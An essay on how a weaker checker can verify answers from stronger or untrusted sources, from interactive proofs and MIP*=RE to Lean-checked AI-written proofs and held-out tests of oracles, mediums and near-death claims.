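If the graphs differ, a source that can tell them apart will correctly identify which one was shuffled every time. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so even a source with unlimited intelligence can only guess. A bluffer passes N rounds with probability (1/2)ᴺ, which is one in 1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty. The checker never has to learn how to tell the graphs apart. A colour-blind man can use the same method to find out whether two balls differ in colour. In each round he hides them behind his back, chooses at random whether to swap them, then shows them to a friend and asks whether he did.

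A bluffer has a 2⁻ᴺ chance of giving N correct answers, but how sure the checker should be that the graphs are different also depends on her prior odds. If she began with odds of a million to one against their being different, twenty correct answers would bring her only to about even odds, and thirty to about a thousand to one in favour. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) is therefore not strictly right to say that she can be sure with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ.

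The calculation also assumes that the coin stays secret. A source that can see it in a mirror will pass every round.

### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, applied this idea to software. People traditionally either prove that a program is correct or try it on examples. Proof is hard, and trying examples gives no mathematical guarantee, according to a research grant abstract on Grantome. A program checker tests only one particular answer from a program, if necessary by asking the program further questions.

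The checker must almost always accept the answer if the program is correct on every input. If the answer is wrong, the checker must almost always report a fault, whatever the program outputs in response to the other questions. The checker doesn't need to look inside the program.

Graph isomorphism was one of their examples. Suppose a program reports only whether two graphs are the same. If the answer is "different", the checker runs the coin-flipping test on the program. If the answer is "the same", the checker uses the program to find the matching one dot at a time. It marks a dot in each graph and runs the program again to see whether the graphs are still the same. If not, the checker moves the second mark to another dot. When it has matched every dot, it compares the lines. If no dot works or the lines don't agree, the program has made a mistake somewhere.

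An oracle that marks its own answers could get a perfect score by always saying yes. But a program that always answers "the same" will fail the checker when given two different graphs, because the checker requires a matching between them and none exists.

The guarantee covers only the answer being checked. A program that passes on some graphs can still be wrong about others, so the checker has to run again for each new answer.

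### How random questions can check a count

The coin-flipping test works for graphs, but researchers later found a way to check a much wider range of claims. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited time asks a source that may be far more powerful random questions until the checker is convinced or catches a lie. Around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan worked out how to use an interactive proof to check the number of solutions to a logic puzzle.

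For example, the condition "x or y" is true in three of the four possible cases. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so its sum over the four cases is 3. A dishonest source might claim that the total is 4.

1. The checker asks the source to add up the two cases of y (0 and 1) and leave x as a variable. The honest answer is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two cases of x, for a total of 3. The source needs a total of 4, so it has to give a different formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
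2. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5. The source's formula gives 11, while the true value is 6. The two formulas are different straight lines, which cross at most once, so the lie had at most one chance in 101 of disappearing here.
3. The source now has to defend 11. With x fixed at 5, the checker asks for a formula in y. The honest answer is 5 − 4y, which gives 5 and 1 and adds up to 6. The source has to offer something that adds up to 11, such as y + 5.
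4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7, and works out the original expression herself: 5 + 7 − 35 = −23. The source's formula gives 12, so she has caught it.

This method is unnecessary for two variables, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ cases to add up, and the checker needs only 100 rounds. Larger puzzles produce curves instead of straight lines, and curves can cross more often, so she has to draw her numbers from a wider range.

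The method can also check a "no" answer. If a puzzle has no solution, its number of solutions is zero, and the checker can test that number like any other. A three-colouring problem can be written as such a puzzle, so a source could convince her that her network of a thousand dots has no three-colouring, although it still couldn't give her a short certificate to keep.

### What each kind of test can reach

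How much a checker can verify depends on what she can do to the source. Taranovsky worked this out for hypercomputers, hypothetical devices that solve problems no ordinary computer can. He asked which of their answers people could trust without assuming that nature isn't set up to mislead them.

| What the checker has | What she can verify | An example |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness | NP | This network has a three-colouring |
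| Random questions | PSPACE | The first player can force a win from this position |
| Random questions and two sources that can't communicate | NEXP | A network too big to write out, but described by a short rule, has a three-colouring |

PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A full winning strategy must include a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent, so it is usually far too long to serve as a certificate. Playing against the source doesn't settle the question either, because losing a hundred games in a row shows only that it plays better than you do. Soon after the work on counting, Shamir proved that interactive proofs cover every question in PSPACE, including this one.

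A computer with enough time and a modest amount of memory could consider every question the checker might ask and find the replies most likely to convince her. Questioning a single source therefore can't distinguish one with unlimited powers from that computer. Taranovsky's limits all come from asking how much computing power would be enough to fool everybody else.

NEXP allows certificates that are exponentially long. A checker couldn't read a whole one, but she can question two sources about small parts of it. Ji and colleagues explain the principle with a problem that can be restated in terms of guests at a party. Suppose each guest has quarrelled with the same number of others, and two sources say they know how to divide the guests between two rooms so that at least 90% of the quarrelling pairs are apart. The checker prevents the sources from communicating. She picks a quarrelling pair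 at random, then randomly picks one of the two guests to ask the first source about. She picks again from the same pair for the second source. Each source has to say which room its guest belongs in. If she asks both about the same guest, they should name the same room. Otherwise they should name different rooms.

If the sources have such a division, they can pass at least 95% of the time. If no division separates more than 60% of the pairs, no strategy will let them pass more than 90% of the time. Over a thousand rounds, that is about 950 passes compared with about 900. The checker looks at only one pair per round, however long the guest list is.

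Judges and detectives question witnesses separately for a similar reason. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse her of adultery in a garden, and Daniel asks each of them alone which tree the lovers were under. They name different trees. The elders might have got away with it if they had agreed on a tree beforehand. But the two sources at the party can't do better than 90%, however long they plan together, because neither knows which guest the other will be asked about. Any plan they agree on amounts to a way of dividing the guests, and if no good division exists, asking about random pairs will reveal that.

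The advantage of questioning two sources depends on keeping them apart. Taranovsky considers the possibility that hypercomputers might communicate without any visible connection, in which case the checker can again verify only answers to problems in PSPACE. Someone questioning two mediums can at least put them in separate buildings, but a person who hears two voices in her head can't separate them, and the voices might have a great deal in common.

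### What MIP\* = RE allows someone to verify

The halting problem is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. You can check a claim that a program will stop by running it until it does, but that might take longer than the age of the universe.

Shorter certificates won't solve this in general, as Leitsch and colleagues show with a simple argument. Suppose a computer could calculate, from a program's length, the longest certificate that would ever be needed to show that the program stops. It could then test every possible text up to that length. If one was a valid certificate, the program stops, and if none was, it runs forever. The computer would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

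Ji and colleagues got round this limit with two sources that share quantum entanglement, a link between particles that coordinates the results of measurements without letting either side send a message. The result is usually written MIP\* = RE. MIP\* is the class of claims that a checker can verify by questioning such sources, and RE is the class of questions where a computer search would eventually confirm every true "yes" but might go on forever if the answer is "no". They showed that a checker can take any program and quickly construct a game of questions and answers with these properties:

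- If the program eventually stops, the two sources have a strategy that passes with probability 1.
- If it never stops, no strategy passes with probability greater than 1/2.

Without waiting for a program to finish, a checker can therefore become convinced that it eventually stops, even if that would take a trillion years. As with the graphs, repeating the game makes a bluff less and less likely to succeed. *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) proves a version of the result for a more restricted kind of game.

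The result does not let her verify that a program runs forever. If the sources fail, the program may never stop, or the sources may not be good enough. Passing the game shows only that this program stops, not that the sources can solve the halting problem, because a long enough ordinary search would have found a winning strategy for any program that stops. Nobody could run the game in practice for a program like that, since the sources would need far too much entanglement.

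### Ramanujan's goddess

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had little formal training, said that his family's goddess, Namagiri, showed him his formulas in dreams. In 1913 he sent pages of results, mostly without proofs, to the mathematician G. H. Hardy in Cambridge. Hardy found that some were already known and some were new, and he thought that a few of the strangest had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Some were wrong. For instance, Ramanujan believed that the error in his formula for the number of primes below a given limit would stay small however high the limit was, but it grows without bound.

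Hardy and others could sort Ramanujan's true results from his false ones without knowing anything about Namagiri, the goddess he credited with them. This was much better than relying on how the ideas felt. In the same way, other mathematicians could check John Nash's theorems without believing his claims about aliens.

The proofs don't show where Ramanujan's formulas came from, as with the geometer who thanked an angel for his theorem. The errors don't settle the question either, because a believer could say that Ramanujan misremembered his dreams, and a sceptic could say that a brilliant man working alone would be expected to make mistakes.

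A well-known story shows how easy it is to be wrong about where an answer came from. Hardy visited Ramanujan in hospital and remarked that his taxi's number, 1729, seemed rather dull. Ramanujan replied at once that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. It is easy to check that 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³ both equal 1729. Checking that no smaller number works takes longer, because you have to go through the smaller sums of two cubes and look for repeats. Ramanujan had written both sums for 1729 in a notebook years earlier, although his reply sounds like a flash of inspiration.

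### When an answer seems too hard for a person

A certificate that is hard to find can still be evidence about where an answer came from. If a man with no computer produces the factors of a 600-digit number, he presumably didn't work them out in his head. That is the idea behind asking the beings people meet on DMT to factor a number. The test depends on there being no fast way to factor large numbers, which nobody has proved. A fast method would exist if P equals NP, and one might exist even if P and NP are different.

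Beliefs about which problems are hard rest largely on failed attempts to solve them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a two-year-old draft on why researchers believed several conjectures about hard problems, including one that was known to be false by the time the post appeared. That conjecture concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The usual method takes time proportional to the square of the list's length, and most experts thought no method could improve on the exponent of 2. The draft's first reason was that many people had worked on the problem without success, which the author called "not mathematical evidence", though worth noting.

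The exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, was refuted in the same month, October 2026. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Given n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", the problem is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. A proposed solution is quick to check, but there are 2ⁿ combinations to search. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Under this hypothesis, a better method might make c smaller, but the number of steps would still multiply by some fixed factor with every few variables added.

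OpenAI announced on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its model had disproved the hypothesis. The new algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of n × (log log n ÷ √log n) steps. The part in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c.

But it drops extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm also doesn't give a faster way to solve other famous problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and P versus NP is still open. Someone who has the solution to a large, difficult 3-SAT puzzle therefore has about as much reason as before to think that finding it took a great deal of work. But "nobody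 could have found this" means that nobody could have found it by any method we know of, and in October experts learned that some of their most trusted beliefs about the limits of possible methods were wrong.

None of this affects the checks. Even if factoring became trivial, multiplying 83 by 97 would still confirm that they are factors of 8,051. The tests for graphs and for counting solutions would also still work, because their guarantees hold even if the source has unlimited computing power.

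### What readers of a machine-checked proof still have to trust

Most readers of the refutation of ETH couldn't have found it themselves. They don't have to trust the model that did, because OpenAI released a proof and had a version of it checked in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about twenty years of human labour. AI can now write such proofs much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days.

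Lean checks every step of a proof, so readers don't need to follow the argument, but they do need to know that it proves the right conclusion. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so if someone states the theorem for all natural numbers and forgets to exclude 0, the statement looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed, but it won't accept a proof of it. The greater danger is a statement that is provable but weaker than the reader thinks.

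OpenAI had released 290 papers with Lean code in an earlier batch, and Xena found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Statements about running time are especially awkward to formalize. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step so obvious that its author left it out when he explained the proof: a computer can compare and combine some strings of bits in a reasonable time. Proving this in Lean is very complicated, because someone has to spell out what the machine does. The ETH result is also about running time, so it matters that Szeider read the formal statement and found that it matches what OpenAI intended. Its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis.

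A correct formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the two proofs don't correspond. If the Lean version states the theorem correctly, the theorem is still proved. But someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be reading an argument that Lean never checked.

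Readers then have to trust the checking program. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean wrongly accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a mistake in Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether each proof is valid. The proof also got past nanoda, an independently written checker, because the week-old version Kumar used had a different mistake. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the report.

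*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) takes this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. Paulson knows of no case where one caught an error of this kind that the main kernel had missed, and he compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find it won't start either. De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because the false proof needed two separate mistakes to get past both checkers, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

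De Moura is right that the second checker made the false proof harder to produce. But it didn't make a false pass as unlikely as multiplying the two checkers' failure rates would suggest, because that calculation applies to proofs that are wrong by accident. The Collatz proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part Lean failed to inspect. Against someone looking for a way to get a false proof accepted, the protection from a second checker depends on whether any proof can exploit both checkers' mistakes at once.

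The developers have since tried to remove such mistakes altogether. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) announced four additional checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own consistency. Breitner, who created con-leche with the help of AI, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) how mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, which assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. This is slightly circular, as Alston found our trust in the senses to be, but it is much less worrying than an oracle that marks its own answers, because Lean could have rejected the proof and people can read it. The software that turns con-leche into a working program might also have faults, so Breitner made a second version in another programming language.

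Most people won't run any of these checkers. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code worked only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People without access to such a machine have to rely on reports from those who have it.

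Soon after ETH was refuted, Anthropic published its own proof, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs designed to be simple rather than to give the fastest possible algorithm. According to Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH* gave a still more elementary proof by late November. A mathematician who doesn't trust Lean, OpenAI or the model can now check the result by working through one of these proofs by hand.

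## What happened when claimed sources were given held-out questions?

Most questions people ask oracles have nothing to do with mathematics, and neither a medium who speaks for a dead uncle nor the uncle himself may be any good at factoring. But the uncle should know what number he wrote on the card in his locked desk, and anyone who can read can check the medium's answer against it. The medium could also have learned the number through a leak, so the value of the test depends on how carefully people set the question and guard the answer.

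### Five rules for a held-out question

Suppose a woman wants to test a medium with a card in a drawer. She can follow five rules.

- **Fix the answer before the medium speaks.** If she only thinks of a number, she may later "remember" thinking of the one the medium gave.
- **Let nobody who knows the answer be present.** This applies to her too. Someone who knows that the number starts with 7 may lean forward when the medium says "seven".
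- **Choose an answer that is hard to guess.** There are a million six-digit codes, but far fewer that are somebody's date of birth.
- **Decide in advance what counts as correct.** If the card shows a lighthouse and the medium says "something tall, near water", she shouldn't be deciding then whether that is a hit.
- **Count every attempt.** This includes attempts that the medium abandons or afterwards calls a warm-up.

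Some of these resemble Fales's conditions for prophecy, but he had no rule against leaks. Following all five makes a leak less likely but not impossible. The remaining chance of a leak limits how much a success can prove, as the earlier calculations showed.

### Croesus and the tortoise

The Greek historian Herodotus describes an early test of this kind in his *Histories*. In the sixth century BC Croesus, the king of Lydia, wanted to know which oracles he could trust before he asked one about going to war. He sent envoys to six Greek oracles, including Delphi, and to the oracle of Ammon in Libya. On the hundredth day after leaving his capital, Sardis, they were to ask each oracle what Croesus was doing at that moment, and bring back the replies in writing.

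After his messengers had left, Croesus thought of something he believed nobody could guess. On the hundredth day he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze pot with a bronze lid. The priestess at Delphi replied in verse that she could smell a tortoise cooking with lamb, with bronze beneath it and bronze on top, which convinced Croesus.

| Rule | Did Croesus follow it? |
|---|---|
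| Answer fixed beforehand | Probably. He chose the dish before he saw any reply, but Herodotus mentions no record of the choice |
| Known to no one present | Yes, at Delphi. The envoys left before he chose, and no messenger could get there from Sardis in a day |
| Unlikely to be guessed | Yes |
| Scored by a rule set in advance | No. Croesus judged the replies himself, though this one left little room for interpretation |
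| Every attempt counted | No. Herodotus gives only the reply from Delphi |

Herodotus says that nobody recorded what the other oracles answered. He adds that Croesus also accepted the oracle of Amphiaraus as truthful, so that oracle may have answered correctly too, or Croesus may have judged its answer leniently.

The test was probably weakest during the journey home. The envoys brought their written replies back to a city where the king's servants may well have known about the tortoise. An envoy who heard the gossip before he reached the palace could have changed his written reply to match. Croesus could have reduced this risk by having a second envoy bring a sealed copy by another route.

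The story may also be unreliable. Herodotus recorded it about a century after the events, and the priests at Delphi, who had received lavish gifts from Croesus, had good reason to make their oracle look accurate. The story is therefore more useful as an example of how to design a test than as evidence about Delphi.

### Gideon's second night

In Judges 6, Gideon wants to be sure that God will use him to save Israel. He leaves a fleece on the threshing floor overnight and asks for dew on the fleece but not on the ground around it. In the morning he wrings a bowlful of water out of the wool.

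But wool soaks up moisture, so a fleece might be wet on dry ground without a miracle. Gideon then asks for the opposite, and the next morning the fleece is dry and the ground is wet. If the wool's absorbency had caused the first result, the fleece should have been wet again.

The second night is what scientists now call a control. Gideon used the same fleece, floor and method, and changed only the result that would count as a sign. The story doesn't say he was thinking about the properties of wool. He seems mainly to have wanted reassurance, since he begs God not to be angry with him for asking again.

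Gideon's fleece test was not a held-out question, because nothing about it was secret. If Gideon made his requests aloud, anyone who overheard them could have poured water on the fleece one night and on the floor the next. Reversing the request rules out explanations that would give the same result both nights, but not a person who knew which result Gideon wanted.

### Thouless's ciphers

Unlike Croesus, people who test mediums normally have to ask a relative or find a document to confirm what the medium says about a dead person, and the medium might have used the same one. Many psychical researchers also believed in telepathy and clairvoyance, so, as Stevenson explains, they could not treat a fact known to any living person, or written down anywhere, as proof that the dead survive.

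One traditional solution was to leave a message in a sealed envelope. But Bean (2019) points out in *Data scientist cracks unsolved cipher* that people can open the envelope only once to check an answer. If the first medium is wrong, living people now know the message, so it can't be used to test another medium.

In 1948 Robert Thouless, a Cambridge psychologist and former president of Britain's Society for Psychical Research, proposed using a cipher instead. He published coded messages and kept the keys in his head, intending to send them through a medium after he died. Anyone could try a suggested key on the published text. Only the right key would produce English, so failed attempts would not use up the test. Thouless also invited mediums to try while he was alive, and supplied objects to help them.

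The first of his ciphers lasted about two weeks. According to Stevenson, a cipher expert broke it while working in spare time. It used the Playfair method, which replaces letters in pairs using a five-by-five grid that begins with a keyword. The keyword was "surprise" and the message was a quotation from *Macbeth*.

Thouless replaced it with a message he had enciphered twice with the Playfair method, using two keywords. He died in 1984. A foundation offered $1,000 to anyone who solved the message within three years of his death, and nobody did. By 1995 the Society for Psychical Research knew of 170 formal attempts since his death and 90 others, mostly from mediums, and all had failed. These figures come from the Los Angeles Times story *UMGTN CMGVP TLGE RVGB*, whose headline is in Thouless's cipher.

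That year James Gillogly, a computer scientist whose hobby was breaking codes, wrote a program to try the words in an unabridged dictionary. After four hours on his laptop, it found the keywords, "black" and "beauty". In the decoded message, Thouless had written that this was a cipher "which will not be read unless I give the keywords".

The key to the last cipher came from a book. For each letter of his message, Thouless took a word from the book, added up the positions of its letters in the alphabet, and moved the message letter forward by that many places, going back to A after Z. For example, the word "to" gives 20 + 15 = 35. Subtracting 26 for a full pass through the alphabet leaves 9, so an A in the message becomes a J.

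Gillogly and a colleague had tried hundreds of books on this cipher, including the Bible and *Black Beauty*. Bean solved it in 2019 by running a program through an online library of about 37,000 English books, as he describes in *The Use of Project Gutenberg and Hexagram Statistics to Help Solve Famous Unsolved Ciphers* (2020). The program scored each decryption by how common its six-letter sequences are in English. After five days and 31,000 books, one decryption contained the string "uccessfulexperimentsof". The key was Francis Thompson's religious poem "The Hound of Heaven", and Thouless's message was that a number of "successful experiments of this kind would give strong evidence for survival".

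All three solutions came from codebreaking. The 260 failed attempts are evidence against the claim that mediums can reliably get information from the dead. They are weaker evidence against survival itself, because Thouless might have survived death but forgotten the words or had no way to send them.

If a medium had produced "black beauty" in 1994, the result would also have been open to doubt, because a sceptic could have suggested that the words came from a computer search. An answer has to stay hard to guess for as long as the test runs, and Thouless could hardly have foreseen personal computers, as Betty Markwick of the Society for Psychical Research told the newspaper. If he had picked two words at random from a list of 20,000, there would have been 400 million possible pairs. That is far too many for 260 guesses to have much chance, but a computer could have tried them all.

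A cipher is better than an envelope because people can try any number of wrong keys, but this also makes it easier for codebreakers to attack. Thouless could have used a long string of random letters, but he needed a key he could remember after death and communicate through a medium. He chose the title of a famous novel and a well-known poem, which a codebreaker would think of early on.

### Stevenson's lock

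Stevenson liked Thouless's idea but thought most people would find enciphering a message too tedious. As far as Thouless knew, only one other person had tried it by 1968. A padlock with a combination its owner could reset would take much less work.

The idea came from the memoir of Helen Greaves, an English psychic. Her husband, Roger, kept documents in a box with a combination lock, and teased her by opening it in front of her while hiding the numbers. After he died in an accident, she and her son spent a long time trying combinations at random. One day she felt that Roger was in contact with her, turned the knob to the numbers that came to her, and the lock opened. She wrote that the "knowledge was in my hand and not in my conscious brain".

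Greaves had watched her husband open the lock many times, so she may have picked up the movements without realising it. That would also explain why she seemed to know them by feel. No one counted how many combinations she and her son had tried before.

Stevenson's test removes the first of these problems if the owner resets the lock in private and never opens it in front of anyone. The padlock he recommended takes three numbers from 1 to 50, which gives the 125,000 combinations of the earlier example. A single guess has a one in 125,000 chance of being right, but at ten seconds a try, somebody could dial every combination in about 350 hours. Whoever keeps the lock therefore has to record every attempt and make sure that nobody is left alone with it.

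Stevenson worried that the dead might forget six digits, so he suggested deriving them from a word or phrase. In his system, A to I stand for 1 to 9, J stands for 0, and the count restarts from 1 at K. The first six letters of "communicate" become 353314, and the owner sets the lock to 35, 33 and 14.

This makes the combination easier to remember but also easier to guess. Stevenson estimated that English has about 20,000 principal words, not all of them six letters long. He admitted that a determined person could work through a dictionary, but said that owners could also use names or foreign words. Thouless and another colleague, J. G. Pratt, wanted owners to pick random numbers first and then find words to fit, because friends or even mediums might know a person's favourite phrase. Stevenson replied that a surviving spirit who had forgotten the phrase couldn't pass the test.

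Both sides had a point. A random combination makes a success more convincing, but a meaningful word is harder to forget, which makes a failure more informative.

Trials with mediums while the owner was alive were to serve as a control, because if a medium opened the lock then, the message could not have come from a dead owner. The living owner could also say whether the medium had found the word as well as the numbers. Stevenson expected a medium who read the owner's mind to get both, and one who somehow saw inside the lock to get only the numbers. A medium who had secretly picked the lock would also get only the numbers, so a success without the word would have needed careful checking.

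Alvarado notes in *Ian Stevenson and Mental Mediumship* that Stevenson, Oram and Markwick published a report of negative results in 1989. Stevenson died in 2007, leaving behind a lock he had set. When The Japan Times described the lock in January 2025, it was at the University of Virginia, still unopened after more than 50 years.

The newspaper also mentioned that the code comes from a six-letter word, which makes it much easier to guess. If there are 5,000 common six-letter words in English, a person alone with the lock could try them all in about 14 hours. A medium who opened it today would therefore be less convincing than one who had opened it before people knew about the word.

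### Pictures that only a floating patient could see

Some people whose hearts have stopped say afterwards that they floated near the ceiling and watched the staff trying to revive them. This claim is unusually easy to test with a held-out question, because a picture facing the ceiling can be seen from above but not from the bed.

Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues (2014), in *AWARE*, tried this in 15 hospitals in the United States, Britain and Austria. They put up about 1,000 shelves where they expected staff to resuscitate patients. Each shelf held a picture visible only from above and had a different picture, a triangle, on its underside. A patient who reported the triangle had probably opened his eyes and looked up, so the triangle helped the researchers detect reports based on ordinary sight.

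The researchers recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests between 2008 and 2012. Of the 330 patients who survived, 140 gave a first interview and 101 of these gave a second. Nine had memories that met the study's definition of a near-death experience, and two of the nine recalled seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. The researchers had put up 1,000 shelves, but 78% of the arrests, including those of both these patients, happened in rooms without one. As a result, they could not put their question to anyone who reported looking down.

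One of the two, a 57-year-old man, was well enough for a detailed interview. He remembered watching from the top corner of the room, and described a heavily built bald man in blue and an automated voice saying "shock the patient". His medical records supported his account, and staff had used a defibrillator that gives spoken instructions. Parnia and colleagues estimated that he had been aware for up to three minutes while his heart was stopped.

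He could have heard the voice while lying in bed. According to a longer quotation in Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies*, he also said that he recognised the bald man when the man visited him the next day. The visit could have supplied details that he then remembered as part of the experience. A picture on a shelf would have been a much better test, because nobody on the ward would have had any reason to mention it.

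In the second study, AWARE II, when someone's heart stopped, researchers brought a tablet that displayed an image facing upwards and headphones that played sounds. They also measured the oxygen in the patient's brain and, where they could, the brain's electrical activity. The Health Research Authority's *AWARE II* gives the planned size as 900 to 1,500 patients.

Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation - II*, report on 567 patients at 25 hospitals. Of these, 53 survived and 28 completed interviews. Eleven had memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness, including six who had what the researchers call a recalled experience of death. Nobody identified the test image, and one person identified the test sounds.

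Psi Encyclopedia says instead that nobody recalled the sounds. Both reports could be right if the person picked out the sounds when prompted but didn't remember hearing them.

So few people took part that the failure to identify the image rules out very little. If 10% of all survivors could really see it, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 28 would identify it. The proper comparison is with the six who had the relevant kind of experience. Even if 39% of such people could see the image, all six would miss it about 5% of the time. Some of the six may never have felt that they were looking down.

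A few successes wouldn't have proved much either. According to Psi Encyclopedia, the interviewers asked people to identify the image from among ten. If all 28 had guessed, about three would have been right.

A later study with the AWARE II tablet shows a worse problem with the sounds. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) tested patients during operations in which surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation. The tablet played the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones. None of the 35 patients interviewed remembered any words or images. But when researchers asked them for the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients named apple, pear and banana. Ross and colleagues call this a possible sign of learning without awareness.

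It may be, but apples, pears and bananas are among the first fruits that many people would name anyway. The researchers could have measured how often this happens by asking the same question of patients who had heard nothing. They could also have had the tablet choose three fruits at random for each patient from a long list. If three people had correctly named fruits such as quince, papaya and fig, guessing would have been a much less likely explanation. If the AWARE II tablet played the same words, that study's one success has the same weakness.

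Critics and defenders of near-death experiences both find support in AWARE II. In NeuroLogica Blog's *AWARE-II Near Death Experience Study* (2022), the neurologist Steven Novella discusses the preliminary results and argues that nothing in either study shows the memories formed during resuscitation. They could have formed later, as patients woke up. AWARE II also recorded near-normal brain activity as late as an hour into resuscitation, which Novella thinks supports the view that the brain produces the experiences. Chest compressions keep some blood flowing, and *Lapses of the Heart* adds that the flow can be uneven after a cardiac arrest, which may let parts of the brain work briefly.

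In *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity*, Greyson and van Lommel (2024) object that the patients with this brain activity were not the ones with the memories. Only two of the 28 people interviewed had usable recordings of their brain activity, and neither was among those with explicit memories. Greyson and van Lommel also question how well anyone can separate brain signals from muscle activity and the effects of chest compressions. They conclude that the study shows little about the brain's role in near-death experiences.

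They are right about that, and the point also weakens the claim that the study has found the brain activity behind the experiences. But it isn't evidence that anyone saw the room from above. In 2014 Parnia and colleagues had written that if many patients who felt they were looking down kept failing to identify the hidden pictures, this could support the view that the experience is an illusion. Neither study came close to testing many such patients, and no one in either study identified a picture. According to NYU Langone, where Parnia works, the AWARE II researchers conclude that research has neither proved nor disproved the reality of what patients report.

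### Guessing a picture before the computer has placed it

Hospital studies get few usable answers because so few patients survive, but a laboratory can collect tens of thousands of answers. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense future events. In the first, people looked at two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they guessed right in 828 of 1,560 trials (53.1%), compared with about 780 expected by chance.

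This design breaks the rule about fixing the answer beforehand because nobody can leak an answer that doesn't exist yet. Apart from real foresight, the main remaining explanations for a positive result are luck, a fault in the random choice of sides, and mistakes or dishonesty by the researchers. Many psychologists suspected that researchers had unintentionally produced such results by trying several analyses and publishing the one that worked.

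The Transparent Psi Project aimed to repeat the experiment in a way that would make this very difficult. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, first had a panel of 29 experts agree on the method before anyone knew the results. Of these experts, 15 accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 rejected it. The researchers then publicly registered their plan, including the rules for when to stop and what to conclude.

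Their other safeguards covered the experiment itself. All the laboratories used the same software on a central server, which posted the data to a public website as they came in, so nobody could delete unwelcome results unnoticed. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session and keep training until they followed the script. Outside auditors reviewed the procedure and the data.

For three of the four main tests, Kekecs and colleagues pooled all the guesses, including those from unfinished sessions, to limit the distortion from people leaving early. Averaging people's scores would give someone who guessed correctly once and left a score of 100%, which would count as much as another person's nine out of 18. Dropping unfinished sessions would exclude the misses of people who quit after a run of them. The fourth test allowed for differences between people, and the researchers would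 draw a conclusion only if all four tests agreed.

At ten laboratories, 2,115 people made 37,836 guesses in trials with erotic pictures. They were right 49.89% of the time, which is about 40 fewer correct guesses than chance would give on average. All four tests favoured the view that people do no better than chance.

With this many guesses, the experiment would very probably have detected a true success rate of 51%. But if people could guess right 50.2% of the time, the results would more often than not have strongly, and wrongly, favoured pure chance. The experiment therefore can't exclude an ability that weak, though it would be useless to someone consulting an oracle.

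Some believers in psychic abilities also think that sceptical experimenters can suppress those abilities. Most of the laboratory heads had little belief in the paranormal, but the one who believed most strongly ran a laboratory that tested 291 of the 2,115 people. The panel had discussed the influence of experimenters before approving the design, so the objection is weak if a believer raises it only after the result.

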